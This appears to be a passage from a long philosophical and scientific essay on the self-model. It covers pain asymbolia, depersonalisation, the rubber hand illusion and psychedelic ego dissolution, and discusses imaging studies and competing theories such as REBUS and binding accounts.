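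### Pain that does not matter

The rubber hand illusion adds something to the body that a person protects, whereas pain asymbolia appears to remove something from it. People with this rare condition, which can follow damage to the insula, can recognise and locate pain, but they do not mind it and may do little to guard against it.

Gerrans (2020), in *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience*, explains pain asymbolia as a failure in one part of the self-model. In his view, the brain models the self at several levels. The most basic, "material me", represents the state of the body. Another, "affective me", represents the self as the one for whom things go well or badly. The highest, "narrative me", contains a person's character and life story. He thinks asymbolia affects only "affective me".

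Suppose a patient with an underactive anterior insula burns a hand. The posterior insula receives signals of the damage, so the patient feels pain in the hand. Normally the anterior insula would help turn these signals into distress. The patient's brain still predicts distress, because past burns were distressing, but none follows. Gerrans thinks this unexplained absence makes the pain seem to be happening to somebody else. He compares it with a condition in which a familiar face produces no feeling of familiarity, so it seems to be a stranger's.

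Gerrans supports the account with evidence that low doses of opioids can make a pain matter less without making it less intense, and that the anterior insula responds to lower doses than the posterior insula does. This shows that the importance of a pain can change separately from the sensation, but it is less clear that the difference has anything to do with a model of the self.

A simpler explanation would be that asymbolia reduces the weight of pain in decisions. In the formula for the hermit crab, setting *w*₁ close to zero would produce a crab that detected shocks but rarely left its shell because of them, and no self-model would be involved. The philosopher Nikola Grahek defended a related view, that these patients have the sensory part of pain without the emotional and motivational part. This explains their indifference to pain, but not by itself why they would feel that the pain belongs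 to somebody else.

The philosopher Colin Klein thinks the sensation may be entirely normal, but that the patient no longer cares about the body in the usual way. He describes asymbolia as a kind of depersonalisation, a description Gerrans adopts. David Bain also appeals to a loss of concern for the body, but uses it to explain why the pain is not unpleasant. On both views, patients should be careless about all bodily dangers, including ones that have not yet caused pain, whereas if Grahek is right and only pain is affected, they should still duck when someone swings a fist at them. Neurologists have described some patients who did not react to threatening gestures, which favours Klein and Bain, though brain damage rarely affects one ability alone.

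Gerrans would reply that a person has to feel the loss of concern to report it, and that the self-model also shapes the sensation, so the pain is not quite the same as before. But on his own account, the patient's self-model still correctly predicts that a burn should cause distress, and it is the response that fails. This makes it hard to call asymbolia a failure of the self-model. If patients who know that burns should cause distress still fail to avoid them, then self-preservation requires a person to care about predicted harm as well as predict it.

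Some patients who have lost the insula on both sides still show emotions, which seems to count against Gerrans's theory. He answers that they have kept emotional *behaviour* but lack feelings such as sadness or remorse. One of them, known as Roger, reacts to a painful stimulus every time it occurs but does not learn to fear the signal that precedes it, so he has trouble preparing for harm. Gerrans thinks this is because Roger doesn't anticipate feeling bad. That explanation fits his theory, but a fault in ordinary conditioning would produce the same behaviour, and conditioning does not require a self-model.

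### Detached from body and feelings

In depersonalisation, the detachment extends well beyond pain. Gerrans quotes one person who says of writing, "my hand is just writing, but I'm not telling it to". Another patient felt anger only "from the outside", through its effects on his body. These people say it feels *as if* someone else were moving the hand or the anger were someone else's, but they do not believe this.

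Gerrans applies the same explanation on a larger scale. The person's body works normally and they know who they are, but an inhibited anterior insula no longer provides the feelings they expect. He notes that researchers often regard this inhibition as an involuntary defence against circumstances the person cannot cope with.

Yet people with depersonalisation often find it terrifying, and *Losing Ourselves* notes that intense fear and hopelessness can accompany it. If "affective me" had simply switched off, they should not care that they had lost it. Deane, Miller and Wilkinson explain the condition as a general loss of control, which fits the fear better but explains the numbness less well. Gerrans could say that only some feelings are missing, but he would then need to explain why fear remains.

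Experimenters can produce mild detachment by interfering with the senses. *Bodily disownership is associated with self-concept fragmentation* draws on an experiment in which 66 people wore headsets showing live video of their own or a friend's body. Delaying the video made the touches they saw lag behind those they felt. People who felt more detached from their own body also had a more fragmented sense of who they were. *Trait dissociation is associated with dissociative experiences arising from disrupted multisensory integration* links such reactions to a general tendency towards detachment. So matching signals from sight and touch help maintain the feeling that the body is one's own, but a few minutes of delayed video do not show what causes a condition that can last for years.

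### The body that reflexes protect

Reflexes don't depend on whether the brain treats a hand as its own. The reflex that pulls a hand away from a pinprick begins with receptors in the real skin and runs through the spinal cord. A rubber hand has no such receptors, so a needle in it cannot set off the reflex, even if the hand feels like one's own. The hidden real hand should still jerk away from a prick, though the brain can strengthen or weaken spinal reflexes and might do so during the illusion. Reader and colleagues found normal motor responses, but those responses did not involve a painful stimulus, so they don't show whether the illusion changes the reflex.

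Protective reactions that begin before contact can follow the brain's model of the body, even when the model is wrong. To tell whether an approaching needle puts them in danger, a person has to know where their body is. During the rubber hand illusion, people react as if the rubber hand were in danger. The error can also involve a whole body. In *Bodily illusion enhances subjective fear of safety-margin violations surrounding the bodily self*, people were more afraid of threats close to a mannequin when they felt that its body was their own. These results support a modest part of claim A, that the brain uses a representation of the body to direct its defences.

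The rubber-hand experiments provide little evidence about flexible self-preservation, because sweating and flinching are not choices. Participants also know that the rubber hand is rubber. If they had time to save only one hand from a falling hammer, they would presumably save the real one, even while the rubber one felt like theirs. The feeling of ownership may determine what people flinch to protect, but they can also use what they know about their bodies when deciding what to save.

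## What psychedelics do to the boundaries of the self

The rubber hand illusion makes people feel for a few minutes that a fake hand is part of their body. Psychedelic drugs can change the sense of self much more broadly, and some people who take a high dose say afterwards that for a while they had no self. This is the most extreme form of ego dissolution, and it matters to the self-model hypothesis because experience seems to continue without a self. But people who say that their self dissolved do not all mean the same thing.

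### What people say they lose

Some people on psychedelics can no longer tell where their body stops. *Looking for the Self* (Millière, 2017) collects early descriptions of LSD experiences in which the line between body and surroundings blurred or vanished, along with newer ones from Erowid, a website with more than 20,000 accounts of drug experiences. One user wrote, "I felt myself mold into the world around me". Another felt "disconnected from my body", which suggests a loss of body ownership, though that person may still have known exactly where their body was.

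People can also stop feeling that they are the ones thinking their thoughts. Psychiatrists know this mainly from schizophrenia, in which patients may believe that somebody else is putting thoughts into their heads. Users of DMT often have the more extreme experience of meeting another being, who may speak to them. In *Computational spirits*, Mago, Deane and colleagues (2026) suggest how this could happen. The brain normally predicts the effects of its own activity and dampens the resulting signals, which is why people find it hard to tickle themselves. If a drug makes people's own thoughts and images harder to predict, the brain may attribute them to someone else.

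A person can also lose the name, memories and plans that make up the narrative self. Millière, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2018), in *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness*, distinguish autobiographical memory and mental time travel from awareness of the body. Letheby (2021), in *Naturalistic Entheogenics*, describes a range from the mildest cases, in which people stop thinking about their own affairs for a few hours, to an apparently complete loss of every form of self-awareness. The narrative self can also change without disappearing. Letheby cites a survey of psychedelic users in which more than 95 per cent said they had discovered how aspects of their lives were affecting their well-being.

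These losses often come with feelings of unity with other people, nature or the universe, but the two are distinct. A person whose sense of self had faded would not necessarily feel joined to anything, and a singer can feel at one with a choir while still knowing their own name.

Ego dissolution can be blissful or terrifying. Millière thinks the difference depends mostly on mood, expectations and experience, since practised users who don't resist tend to enjoy it. Many people fear during it that they are dying. If LeDoux is right that fear requires people to represent themselves as the one in danger, anyone who is afraid of dissolving still has at least a partly working self-model.

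### Drugs and doses

Psilocybin (the active compound in magic mushrooms), LSD and DMT are classic psychedelics, which act mainly by stimulating the serotonin 2A receptor. Millière cites a pooled analysis of eight psilocybin experiments that linked high scores for boundlessness, a measure that includes unity and a pleasant sense of detachment, to doses of at least 0.215 mg per kilogram of body weight, or about 15 mg for someone who weighs 70 kg. Even at 0.315 mg per kilogram, or about 22 mg, only 22 per cent of participants passed the threshold for a strong experience of this kind. Letheby says that as many as half to two-thirds of volunteers have a mystical-type experience, which combines unity with a sense of having transcended the self, after a fairly high dose in favourable conditions. The two figures come from different questionnaires, so the difference between them doesn't show how much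 the conditions contribute.

In *Ego-Dissolution and Psychedelics*, Nour, Evans and colleagues (2016) asked users of LSD and similar drugs to estimate their dose on a scale from less than 50 to more than 300 micrograms of LSD or its equivalent. Ego dissolution increased with dose, but the rank correlation was only 0.37, so dose accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation.

DMT acts within moments when people inject or inhale it. In the 1990s Richard Strassman gave 60 volunteers more than 400 injections of DMT, and Mago and colleagues report that half of those who received high doses encountered beings. In a later study of recreational users, 34 of 36 DMT experiences included such an encounter. People who encounter another being still distinguish self from other to some degree, even if they have lost track of their bodies.

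Users of 5-MeO-DMT, a chemical relative of DMT, more often describe a sudden and nearly complete loss of self with few images. They typically inhale about 5 to 20 mg. Much of the evidence consists of users' own accounts, which give little reliable information about dose. Millière used software to sort thousands of Erowid reports on seven substances, including 5-MeO-DMT, and found descriptions of ego dissolution in about 7 per cent of them.

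Unlike psilocybin, the anaesthetic ketamine acts mainly by blocking a type of glutamate receptor. At doses too low to cause unconsciousness, such as the 0.5 mg per kilogram that doctors often infuse for depression, people may feel that they are floating or detached from their bodies. Millière describes experiments in which ketamine and psilocybin both raised scores on a questionnaire written for people with schizophrenia. Volunteers reported a blurred boundary between self and world, and a weaker sense of being a single, coherent self. So stimulating the 2A receptor is not the only way to produce ego dissolution.

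### The Ego-Dissolution Inventory

Most early imaging studies measured ego dissolution with a single question. Nour and colleagues wanted a more reliable measure, so they wrote eight statements with advice from six scientists. People rate each statement from 0 ("No, not more than usually") to 100, and their score is the average. To test whether the statements measured one thing, the researchers mixed them with eight about ego inflation, the feeling of being unusually confident and important. They collected ratings of 1,828 drug experiences from 691 people. The table gives each item's loading, which indicates how closely answers to it followed what the ego-dissolution items had in common.

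| What the item asks about | Loading |
|---|---|
| Disintegration of the self or ego | 0.90 |
| Loss of all sense of ego | 0.89 |
| Dissolution of the self or ego | 0.88 |
| Disappearance of all notion of self and identity | 0.85 |
| Feeling at one with the universe | 0.83 |
| Union with other people | 0.70 |
| Less self-importance | 0.66 |
| Less absorption in one's own concerns | 0.62 |

Several tests give good evidence that the inventory measures something characteristic of psychedelics. Scores for ego dissolution correlated at 0.74 with a separate measure of unity. They rose with the dose of psychedelics, but hardly rose with the dose of cocaine or alcohol. Cocaine instead raised scores for ego inflation. Using only these two scores, a computer program could tell a typical psychedelic experience from a typical cocaine experience 90 per cent of the time.

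It is much weaker evidence about what that something is. Four of the eight items ask nearly the same question, so, as Millière points out, we should expect people to answer them alike. He also objects that "self" and "ego" are vague. None of the items mentions the body or the ownership of thoughts. People whose experiences differ in important ways can also get the same average. Someone who gives 100 to the four items about losing the self and 0 to the rest scores 50. So does someone who feels at one with everybody, forgets their worries and feels unimportant, but never loses their sense of self.

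Later work suggests that the eight items do not all measure the same thing. *Phenomenological assessment of psychedelics induced experiences* tested a German translation on 836 people and rejected the original structure, which had one factor for dissolution and one for inflation. Only five of the eight items formed a consistent measure of ego dissolution. Lynn, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validation of the ego dissolution scale*, gave 527 students a different questionnaire about everyday life, and the answers separated into two factors, unity and loss of ego. High doses of psychedelics may produce both at once, which would explain why Nour and colleagues saw them as one thing.

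People can also score high on the inventory without taking a drug. In *Group VR experiences can produce ego attenuation and connectedness comparable to psychedelics*, people averaged 40 after sharing a virtual reality session, which the researchers compare to the effect of about 100 micrograms of LSD. Either virtual reality has a remarkably strong effect, or people can reach 40 mainly by feeling connected to others.

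### From a receptor to the cortex

The classic psychedelics act through the 2A receptor, and the best evidence for this comes from blocking it. *Psilocybin for Treating Psychiatric Disorders* describes an experiment with 26 men in which psilocybin altered the brain's responses to images and caused visual disturbances. Ketanserin, a drug that blocks the 2A receptor, prevented these effects. That experiment was about vision, but volunteers who take ketanserin before LSD also report few of its usual effects, including those on the self.

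Many 2A receptors sit on pyramidal neurons, the large cells that carry signals from one part of the cortex to another. Stimulating the receptors makes these cells more excitable and disrupts the timing of their firing. *Psilocybin reduces low frequency oscillatory power and neuronal phase-locking* reports that, in awake rodents, psilocybin weakened slow rhythms in the anterior cingulate cortex and left individual neurons less synchronized with the surrounding activity.

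Stimulating 2A receptors is thought to release glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. To look for this effect in people, Mason, Kuypers and colleagues (2020), in *Me, myself, bye*, gave 30 volunteers 0.17 mg of psilocybin per kilogram of body weight and another 30 a placebo, and measured their glutamate with a powerful scanner. Relative to a reference substance, glutamate in the psilocybin group was 8 per cent higher in the medial prefrontal cortex (effect size 0.80) and about 12 per cent lower in the hippocampus, which is important for memory (effect size 0.69).

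Both changes were related to what people felt. Higher prefrontal glutamate was associated with anxious ego dissolution, and lower hippocampal glutamate with the more pleasant kind. The statistical patterns behind these two findings accounted for 36 and 28 per cent of the shared variation. But the analysis related seven variables to each other in only 30 people. The scanner produced usable glutamate readings for 24 of them in the prefrontal cortex and 21 in the hippocampus, and the researchers estimated the missing values. The dose was also modest, and *Default Mode Network Modulation by Psychedelics*, a systematic review, describes it as too low for total ego dissolution. The evidence that prefrontal glutamate rose is therefore stronger than the evidence linking that rise to changes in the sense of self.

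### Networks that lose their borders

Most imaging studies measure functional connectivity, the extent to which activity in two brain regions rises and falls together. *Increased global functional connectivity correlates with LSD-induced ego-dissolution* (Tagliazucchi, Roseman and colleagues, 2016) reports scans of volunteers after an injection of 75 micrograms of LSD and after a placebo. The researchers divided the brain into 401 regions and calculated each region's average correlation with all the others. Under LSD, connectivity rose most in the frontal and parietal cortex and the thalamus. Many of these areas are rich in serotonin 2A receptors, and the pattern of increases did not match the distribution of two other serotonin receptors.

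People whose connectivity rose more on LSD at the temporo-parietal junction and in the insula also reported more ego dissolution. The temporo-parietal junction, where the parietal and temporal lobes meet, is involved in out-of-body experiences. The insula was discussed earlier in connection with interoception and with pain that doesn't matter to the person feeling it. Participants rated six aspects of the experience, and only ego dissolution correlated with connectivity after the researchers corrected for testing so many regions. But the researchers discarded five of the 20 participants because of head movement, and the remaining 15 still moved more on LSD. Correlations that pass a strict threshold in such a small group also tend to be overestimates.

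In *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain*, Siegel, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) scanned seven volunteers about 18 times each, before, during and after 25 mg of psilocybin and 40 mg of the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin). They analyzed data from six of them. If the normal day-to-day change in a person's brain connectivity is 1, methylphenidate produced a change of 1.10 and psilocybin one of 3.52. The difference between two people was 3.53, so for a few hours psilocybin changed a person's connectivity about as much as connectivity differs from one person to another.

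Larger brain changes went with higher scores on a questionnaire about mystical experience, and the amount of change accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in scores across 16 drug sessions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because six of those sessions used methylphenidate, a stimulant. If methylphenidate changed the brain little and produced little mystical experience, the difference between the drugs would create a strong correlation even if brain change and mystical experience were unrelated across the ten psilocybin sessions. The questionnaire covers awe and the loss of time and space as well as unity. One of the authors was a participant.

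In the same experiment, psilocybin disrupted people's brain networks less while they were doing a task. They had to judge whether a spoken phrase matched a picture, and on psilocybin they were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Therapists use a similar method when they ask an overwhelmed patient to pay attention to something in the room.

Because each study had so few participants, results often conflicted. Two research groups had published nearly opposite maps of where psychedelics raise connectivity with the rest of the brain. *An international mega-analysis of psychedelic drug effects on brain circuit function* (2026) therefore used the same method to reprocess 11 sets of brain scans, covering 267 people and five drugs. The clearest common effect was stronger coupling between networks that handle abstract thought and networks that handle vision, touch and movement. LSD and psilocybin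 had very similar effects. DMT had the largest effects, but the data came from only 16 people. The nine people who took ayahuasca, a brew that contains DMT, showed a different pattern.

In August 2026 Devon Stoliker, Adeel Razi and colleagues published a psilocybin study that Monash University's *World's largest study on psychedelic psilocybin finds organisation hidden in the chaos* describes as the largest of its kind. Nautilus' *What a Blissful Psychedelic Trip Looks Like Inside the Brain* reports that the 62 participants had never taken a psychedelic before. Networks that normally process the inner and the outer world separately became integrated, a state that an earlier version of the paper, *Psychedelics Align Brain Activity with Context*, calls embeddedness. Patterns in the scans also tracked how intensely each person felt the effects. Stronger coupling between these networks does not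 by itself explain why people feel continuous with the world, because a brain can process two things together without representing them as one thing. For example, people combine the sight and sound of a passing car and still perceive the car as separate from themselves.

Stoliker sees hidden organisation in what looks like disorder, whereas other researchers emphasise the disorder itself. Petrova (2026) reports in *New study sheds light on how DMT alters brain waves* that DMT made brain waves more random, and that the more random they became, the more strongly people felt their sense of self dissolve. Both findings can be true, because signals may become less regular over time while different networks become more alike. *LSD alters dynamic integration and segregation in the human brain* adds that the effects vary from moment to moment. Ego dissolution was related to the brain's organisation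 only during periods when its networks were highly integrated, so an average over a whole scan may miss much of this relationship.

### Does the default mode network go quiet?

In popular accounts, psychedelics dissolve the ego by silencing the default mode network. This network includes parts of the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, and it is most active when people daydream, remember their past or think about themselves. *The entropic brain* summarises the psilocybin experiments that led to this claim. In one, 15 volunteers received 2 mg by injection. Blood flow fell in several parts of the brain, including central parts of this network, and did not rise in any. A second experiment with another 15 people, using a different scanning method, gave similar results.

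Later evidence supports part of the claim. In Siegel's experiment, connectivity changed more in the default mode network than in any other. Mason and colleagues found that activity across its regions was less coordinated on psilocybin. Tagliazucchi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the more a brain rhythm called alpha weakened in the back of the network, the more ego dissolution people reported.

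But "quiet" can mean less blood flow, weaker rhythms or weaker connections, and a region can show one of these without the others. Tagliazucchi and colleagues also cite evidence that psychedelics make frontal and temporal areas more active, as measured by glucose use, and that people with larger increases reported more ego dissolution.

The effect also occurs in other networks. Mason and colleagues found weaker connections within the visual and auditory networks. In the pooled data, connections within networks weakened only slightly to moderately. The largest average reductions were in the visual and movement networks and in one of the three parts of the default mode network. On LSD, ego dissolution was correlated with connectivity in regions that included part of the default mode network, but connectivity there had increased.

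A simpler reason for doubt is that the default mode network becomes less active whenever people concentrate on something outside themselves, such as finding a parking space, yet they keep their sense of self. Less activity there might explain why people on psychedelics stop thinking about their own affairs, but it doesn't explain why they stop sensing where their body ends.

### Relaxed beliefs or stronger ones

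The best-known explanation is REBUS, short for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics", which Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston proposed in 2019. According to REBUS, psychedelics reduce the precision of the brain's high-level predictions, including those about the self, so that signals from lower levels have more influence. If the brain predicts a boundary between self and world with less confidence, the sense of that boundary becomes easier to lose.

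In the earlier rubber hand example, the odds of ownership started at 1 to 4. Matching strokes multiplied them by 20 and mistimed strokes halved them, giving probabilities of 0.83 and 0.11 respectively. If a drug relaxed the initial belief until the odds were even, those probabilities would rise to 0.95 and 0.33. So REBUS predicts that people on a psychedelic will feel some ownership of a false hand even when the strokes don't match.

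REBUS fits the disturbed timing of cortical neurons, since high-level predictions presumably depend on cells working together. It fits less well with the finding by Petrova (2026), in *Psychedelics reduce bottom-up brain activity in the default mode network*, that psychedelics consistently reduced the flow of activity from sensory areas into higher regions. If sensory signals gain influence, as REBUS holds, one might expect more of them to reach these regions. Siegel and colleagues also found weaker responses to pictures in the primary visual cortex. A defender of REBUS could answer that sensory signals still gain relative influence if predictions weaken more than the signals do.

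A harder problem for REBUS is that people often leave a psychedelic experience more certain of something. Mago and colleagues cite a survey of 2,561 people who had met beings on DMT, in which more than half of those who had been atheists no longer called themselves atheists afterwards. Adam Safron and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that psychedelics can also strengthen beliefs, an effect they call SEBUS. This would explain why people see faces in wallpaper, find deep meaning in ordinary things and sometimes become paranoid. They suggest that beliefs may relax mainly when the 2A receptor is stimulated very strongly, and that beliefs can strengthen at other levels of stimulation, depending on the circumstances and the part of the brain.

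The two ideas explain feelings of unity differently. A person might feel at one with the universe because the belief in a separate self has weakened, or because the belief that everything is connected has grown stronger. In the rubber hand example, suppose a drug strengthened the belief that rubber hands are not one's own, changing the odds to 1 to 20. Matching strokes would then raise the probability that the hand is one's own to only 0.5. An experiment could therefore distinguish between the two ideas. But a theory that allows beliefs to relax or strengthen, depending on dose and circumstances, can explain almost any result afterwards. Safron's proposal needs advance predictions of which beliefs will change, in which direction and at which dose.

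### Unbinding the self

Letheby and Philip Gerrans, whose account of pain asymbolia also relied on the self-model, have a more specific theory based on binding, the process by which the brain combines features such as red, round and shiny into one object, such as an apple. They propose that the self-model does something similar for a person's whole mental life. It represents a single, lasting owner, and the brain uses this representation to tie together perceptions, feelings and plans according to how much they matter to the organism. Like Metzinger, they think that no such owner exists, but that representing one is useful.

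An experiment by the psychologist Jie Sui and colleagues illustrates how this might work. They told people that one simple shape, such as a triangle, stood for themselves, another for a friend and another for a stranger. When people then had to check whether shapes and labels matched, they were faster and more accurate with their own shape, even though they had learned the association only a few minutes earlier.

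Letheby and Gerrans propose that psychedelics weaken the high-level model that does this binding. Perceptions and thoughts continue but are no longer tied to an owner, and attention can settle on things unrelated to the person's goals. This account explains thoughts without a thinker better than a general relaxation of beliefs does. It also makes sense of the link with the insula, which belongs to a network that picks out what matters to the organism. Because the theory is about a function rather than a receptor, it can also cover ketamine.

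Unbinding explains the feeling of unity less well. Removing an owner should leave perceptions that belong to nobody rather than a feeling of belonging to everything. Letheby and Gerrans could extend the theory by saying that the brain still has to describe the situation somehow, and that "everything is one" is a natural description when no line separates self from world. Unbinding is also compatible with REBUS, because the self-model may stop binding when its predictions lose precision. The theories differ over whether the self is special. If it is, the advantage for one's own shape should shrink under the drug as ego dissolution deepens, even in people whose other beliefs have hardly changed. If REBUS is a complete explanation, well-established beliefs unrelated to the self should weaken just as much.

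### What participants know, expect and remember

In placebo-controlled experiments with psychedelics, participants can usually tell within an hour what they received, although the placebo is meant to prevent this. Tagliazucchi and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers, who had all taken psychedelics before, could probably tell LSD from the placebo. Siegel and colleagues used methylphenidate because it raises the heart rate about as much as psilocybin does, but it doesn't cause psilocybin's visual distortions. People who realise that they have taken LSD and have heard that it dissolves the ego may look for signs of this, or describe a vaguer feeling in those terms. The participants in Stoliker's study had not taken psychedelics before, but they may still have had expectations.

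Expectations shape what people experience. Mago and colleagues report that people who take psychedelics in a ritual often meet the kinds of beings their culture has led them to expect. The rubber hand experiments showed that suggestible people can easily produce an experience that fits the occasion. The virtual reality session suggests that an impressive setting can also raise ego dissolution scores.

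These reports also rely on memory. In the survey by Nour and colleagues, people typically described their most intense psychedelic experience one to five years after it happened. Many came from online psychedelics groups, where "ego death" is a familiar phrase. Mason's volunteers answered six hours after taking the drug, which is much better but still after the peak. People can't fill in a questionnaire at the height of ego dissolution, and later they may not be able to tell whether the experience lacked a sense of self or they just remember it badly.

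Expectation is unlikely to fully explain ego dissolution. People who take the blocker ketanserin before LSD can expect ego dissolution as much as anyone, yet they report little of it. A stricter experiment would give every participant LSD and tell them so, but secretly give half of them ketanserin first. Both groups would start with the same expectations, although the ketanserin group would soon notice that very little was happening.

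## Whether experience without a self refutes the theory

Since expectation alone is unlikely to explain ego dissolution, some philosophers take the most extreme descriptions of it at face value, and think they refute claim B, that being conscious consists in having a self-model or at least requires one. Millière and colleagues have argued this, and so has Letheby (2020), in *Being for no-one*. Their argument has three steps:

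1. If consciousness requires a self-model, no experience can be wholly selfless.
2. Some experiences that people have on drugs or while meditating are wholly selfless.
3. Therefore consciousness does not require a self-model.

Deane explains that Millière distinguishes six kinds of self-consciousness. An experience is a counterexample to claim B only if it lacks all six, because a defender of the claim can say that experience requires at least one kind, no matter which.

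Letheby finds the best candidates for experience without a self among people who have taken DMT or 5-MeO-DMT. One of Strassman's DMT volunteers saw a yellow-white light, became part of it, and was "devoid of self, of thought, of time, of space". Only the light remained, with a feeling of stillness and ecstasy. The writer Michael Pollan had a much worse experience on 5-MeO-DMT. He felt terror, which continued after his "I" had gone. The thought came that this might be death, "though there was no longer a thinker to have it".

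The first step of the argument holds only if the self-model must appear in experience. Letheby argues against the Subjectivity Principle of the philosophers Alexandre Billon and Uriah Kriegel, which holds that people experience every conscious state as their own. Apple juice and a banana smoothie taste different, but whoever drinks them experiences both tastes as theirs. If claim B implies this principle, a single experience without a self refutes claim B. But if claim B requires only an unconscious self-model, Pollan's description cannot refute it. Anyone who defends this version still has to explain how a self-model that contributes nothing to an experience could make that experience conscious.

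### Were they conscious at the time?

Billon and Kriegel defended their principle against cases from psychiatry. People with depersonalisation say that their thoughts and movements do not seem to be theirs. Billon and Kriegel accept this, but suggest that those particular states are not conscious. A person can sometimes report a state and act on it even though it does not feel like anything. They cite one patient who felt "like a zombie" and another who said it was somebody else who "feels mechanically". They give a different explanation for schizophrenic patients who say they find other people's thoughts in their minds. Billon and Kriegel think these thoughts keep the sense of self but have an added quality of alienness.

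Letheby replies that people do not talk about psychedelics in this way. They describe intense and memorable experiences, and the only reason to call these experiences unconscious would be the principle being tested. A defender could still insist that selfless experiences cannot exist because the principle is true. Letheby compares this with David Hume's argument that the evidence for a law of nature outweighs any testimony to a miracle. The defender's argument would work only if the case for the principle were overwhelming, and Letheby suspects that much of the principle's appeal comes from the difficulty of imagining experience without a self.

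This seems right about the volunteer who saw the white light, but less convincing about people who describe a void. One user of 5-MeO-DMT could not see, hear, smell, taste or feel anything. Perhaps such people lose consciousness for a moment and remember only how it faded and returned. Letheby answers that the same user went on to describe infinite bliss. But somebody who has lost track of time may not know whether the bliss came during the void or as it ended.

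Brain recordings might help show whether 5-MeO-DMT users are conscious at the point where they later say that nothing was left. In the interview *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, Laukkonen describes measurements from meditators who can make themselves lose consciousness completely. Activity in different brain regions became less correlated, as it does under general anaesthesia. The same change in 5-MeO-DMT users at that point would suggest a gap in consciousness. If the correlations remained, Letheby's case would be stronger.

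It is also unclear what these people lost. Pollan wrote that his "I" had expanded to become everything there was, which sounds more like a self without boundaries than no self. People may describe losing the boundary as losing the self because they assume that a self must have a boundary. Letheby thinks Pollan's remark about the missing thinker counts against this reading, but concedes that it is hard to decide conclusively between the two readings.

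### For-me-ness

Another reply is that a very thin form of self-awareness survives. The philosopher Marie Guillot distinguishes three things that people often conflate. Someone with a headache may be aware of herself ("me-ness"), aware that the headache is hers ("mineness"), or simply aware of the headache she is having ("for-me-ness"). Dan Zahavi and Kriegel hold that for-me-ness is part of every experience. They think of it as the way in which all items in experience are present to somebody, rather than as one more item, like a taste or an ache. On this view, Pollan lost me-ness and mineness, but his terror was still present to him.

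Letheby answers with a dilemma. If for-me-ness makes a difference to what an experience is like, Pollan's description is about as clear an account of its absence as anyone could give. A defender who rejects even this description risks using "for-me-ness" as another word for consciousness. If for-me-ness makes no difference, it is only a fact about whose experience it is, and the defender has conceded that an experience need not include any awareness of a self.

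Zahavi finds it odd to say that it makes no difference to experience whose nausea it is, since feeling sick is nothing like watching someone else feel sick. Letheby agrees that the two are nothing alike, but says this is because one is an experience of a stomach and the other of a face. The comparison therefore does not show that nausea also includes a sense that it is mine.

The two sides also disagree about a patient called DP, who could see normally but had to work out that he was the one seeing. Zahavi and Kriegel say that DP's experience still had the minimum of for-me-ness. Letheby replies that Pollan's experience must then have had less than the minimum. DP could at least discover, while he was looking, that the experience had an owner, whereas Pollan had no idea of anyone it could belong to.

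The dilemma does not quite settle the matter, because people might overlook for-me-ness even when little else is left. If it accompanies every experience, they have never noticed it come or go. Pollan could then sincerely report that nothing of himself remained and be wrong. But this also weakens the case that for-me-ness exists, because nobody could discover by introspection a feature that never varies. Even if Zahavi and Kriegel are right, their view does not save claim B. Being aware of a headache does not require representing what one's body needs or can do, so for-me-ness is not a self-model.

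Letheby thinks experience seems to need a subject because the brain nearly always represents one, as an efficient way to predict and control. This puts him close to claim A, although he rejects the principle behind claim B.

### Remembering what happened to nobody

People remember an event, such as a party, by remembering being there. If nobody seemed to be present during an experience, it is puzzling that anyone could later remember it as their own. A critic could take the "I" in Pollan's "I remained conscious" as evidence that some sense of self survived.

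Letheby thinks it may just be a habit of language. He thinks Pollan worked out afterwards that the experience had been his. The experience took place in Pollan's brain, so it could affect his memory and speech far more directly than anyone else's, whether or not his brain represented the experience as belonging to anyone at the time.

This is a good answer to the claim that experiences without a self could not be remembered, but it also makes the reports less reliable. If the brain can add an owner to a memory later, it can presumably also remove one that was there. Letheby cites brain scans in which ego dissolution accompanies changes in networks that other research has linked to the sense of self. That evidence is mixed. It supports the view that something about the self changed during the experience, but it cannot show that no part of the self remained.

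### When only feeling is left

Deane (2020), in *Dissolving the self*, accepts that the self-model largely breaks down and proposes how this happens. He starts from the idea, from REBUS, that psychedelics reduce the precision of the brain's higher levels. On his account, because these levels deal with longer stretches of time, the brain then fits its model to what is happening now. The results of the person's own actions become unpredictable, and the brain stops representing the person as their cause. Deane notes that people usually lose the boundaries of the body before they lose their life story. He suggests that the highest levels change least when many errors arrive from lower levels, so changing them may take a high dose.

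Deane concludes that if people remain conscious when their model no longer reaches into the future, then temporal thickness shapes ordinary experience but is probably not the same thing as consciousness. This conclusion conflicts with Friston's view.

In his 2021 paper, Deane argues that subjective valuation, which people feel as things going well or badly, is a part of the self-model that survives dissolution. Bliss and terror can remain when the rest has gone. He gives two reasons why dissolution is so often blissful. Unmet goals stop mattering, and every sensation seems full of information, which the brain treats as success. He says terror occurs when dissolution is "incomplete", which he attributed in an earlier paper to resistance or too small a dose.

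Pollan's report makes it unclear whether the theory is still testable, because he describes both a total loss of self and continuing terror. Deane could reply that the terror shows the dissolution was incomplete, but then "complete dissolution is blissful" would be true by definition. Deane also says that his theory does not require self-consciousness in the strict sense of awareness of oneself *as* oneself, so selfless states cannot count against it. That is fair, but it means that the theory, on this reading, does not support the version of claim B that Letheby attacks.

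Deane doubts that the roundworm *C. elegans* is conscious because it lacks a model reaching far into the future. His reply also undermines that reason. If a person can lose this temporal depth and still feel bliss, a worm's lack of it is a poor reason to deny that the worm feels anything. Deane could answer that dissolution of the self never removes the depth completely, but he would then have to say how much depth consciousness requires.

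A vivid experience that was neither pleasant nor unpleasant would seem to refute his theory. However, he allows for experiences that are rich in perception and poor in feeling, and insists that even these involve a little valuation. A better test would check whether the brain still responds differently to outcomes that are better and worse than expected, rather than depend on what people say they felt. If that difference disappeared at the height of an experience that people later described as vivid, valuation would not be what makes experience conscious.

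### Pure awareness

Some meditators describe selfless states without having taken drugs. In early 2020 Metzinger and his colleagues surveyed people about "pure awareness", the experience of being conscious of little or nothing except awareness itself. Metzinger (2024) reports in *The Elephant and the Blind* that more than 3,500 people from 57 countries took part and 1,403 provided usable data. Their average age was 52, and over 77 per cent meditated regularly. They answered 92 questions and could describe an episode in their own words. The book reproduces more than 500 of the 841 usable descriptions.

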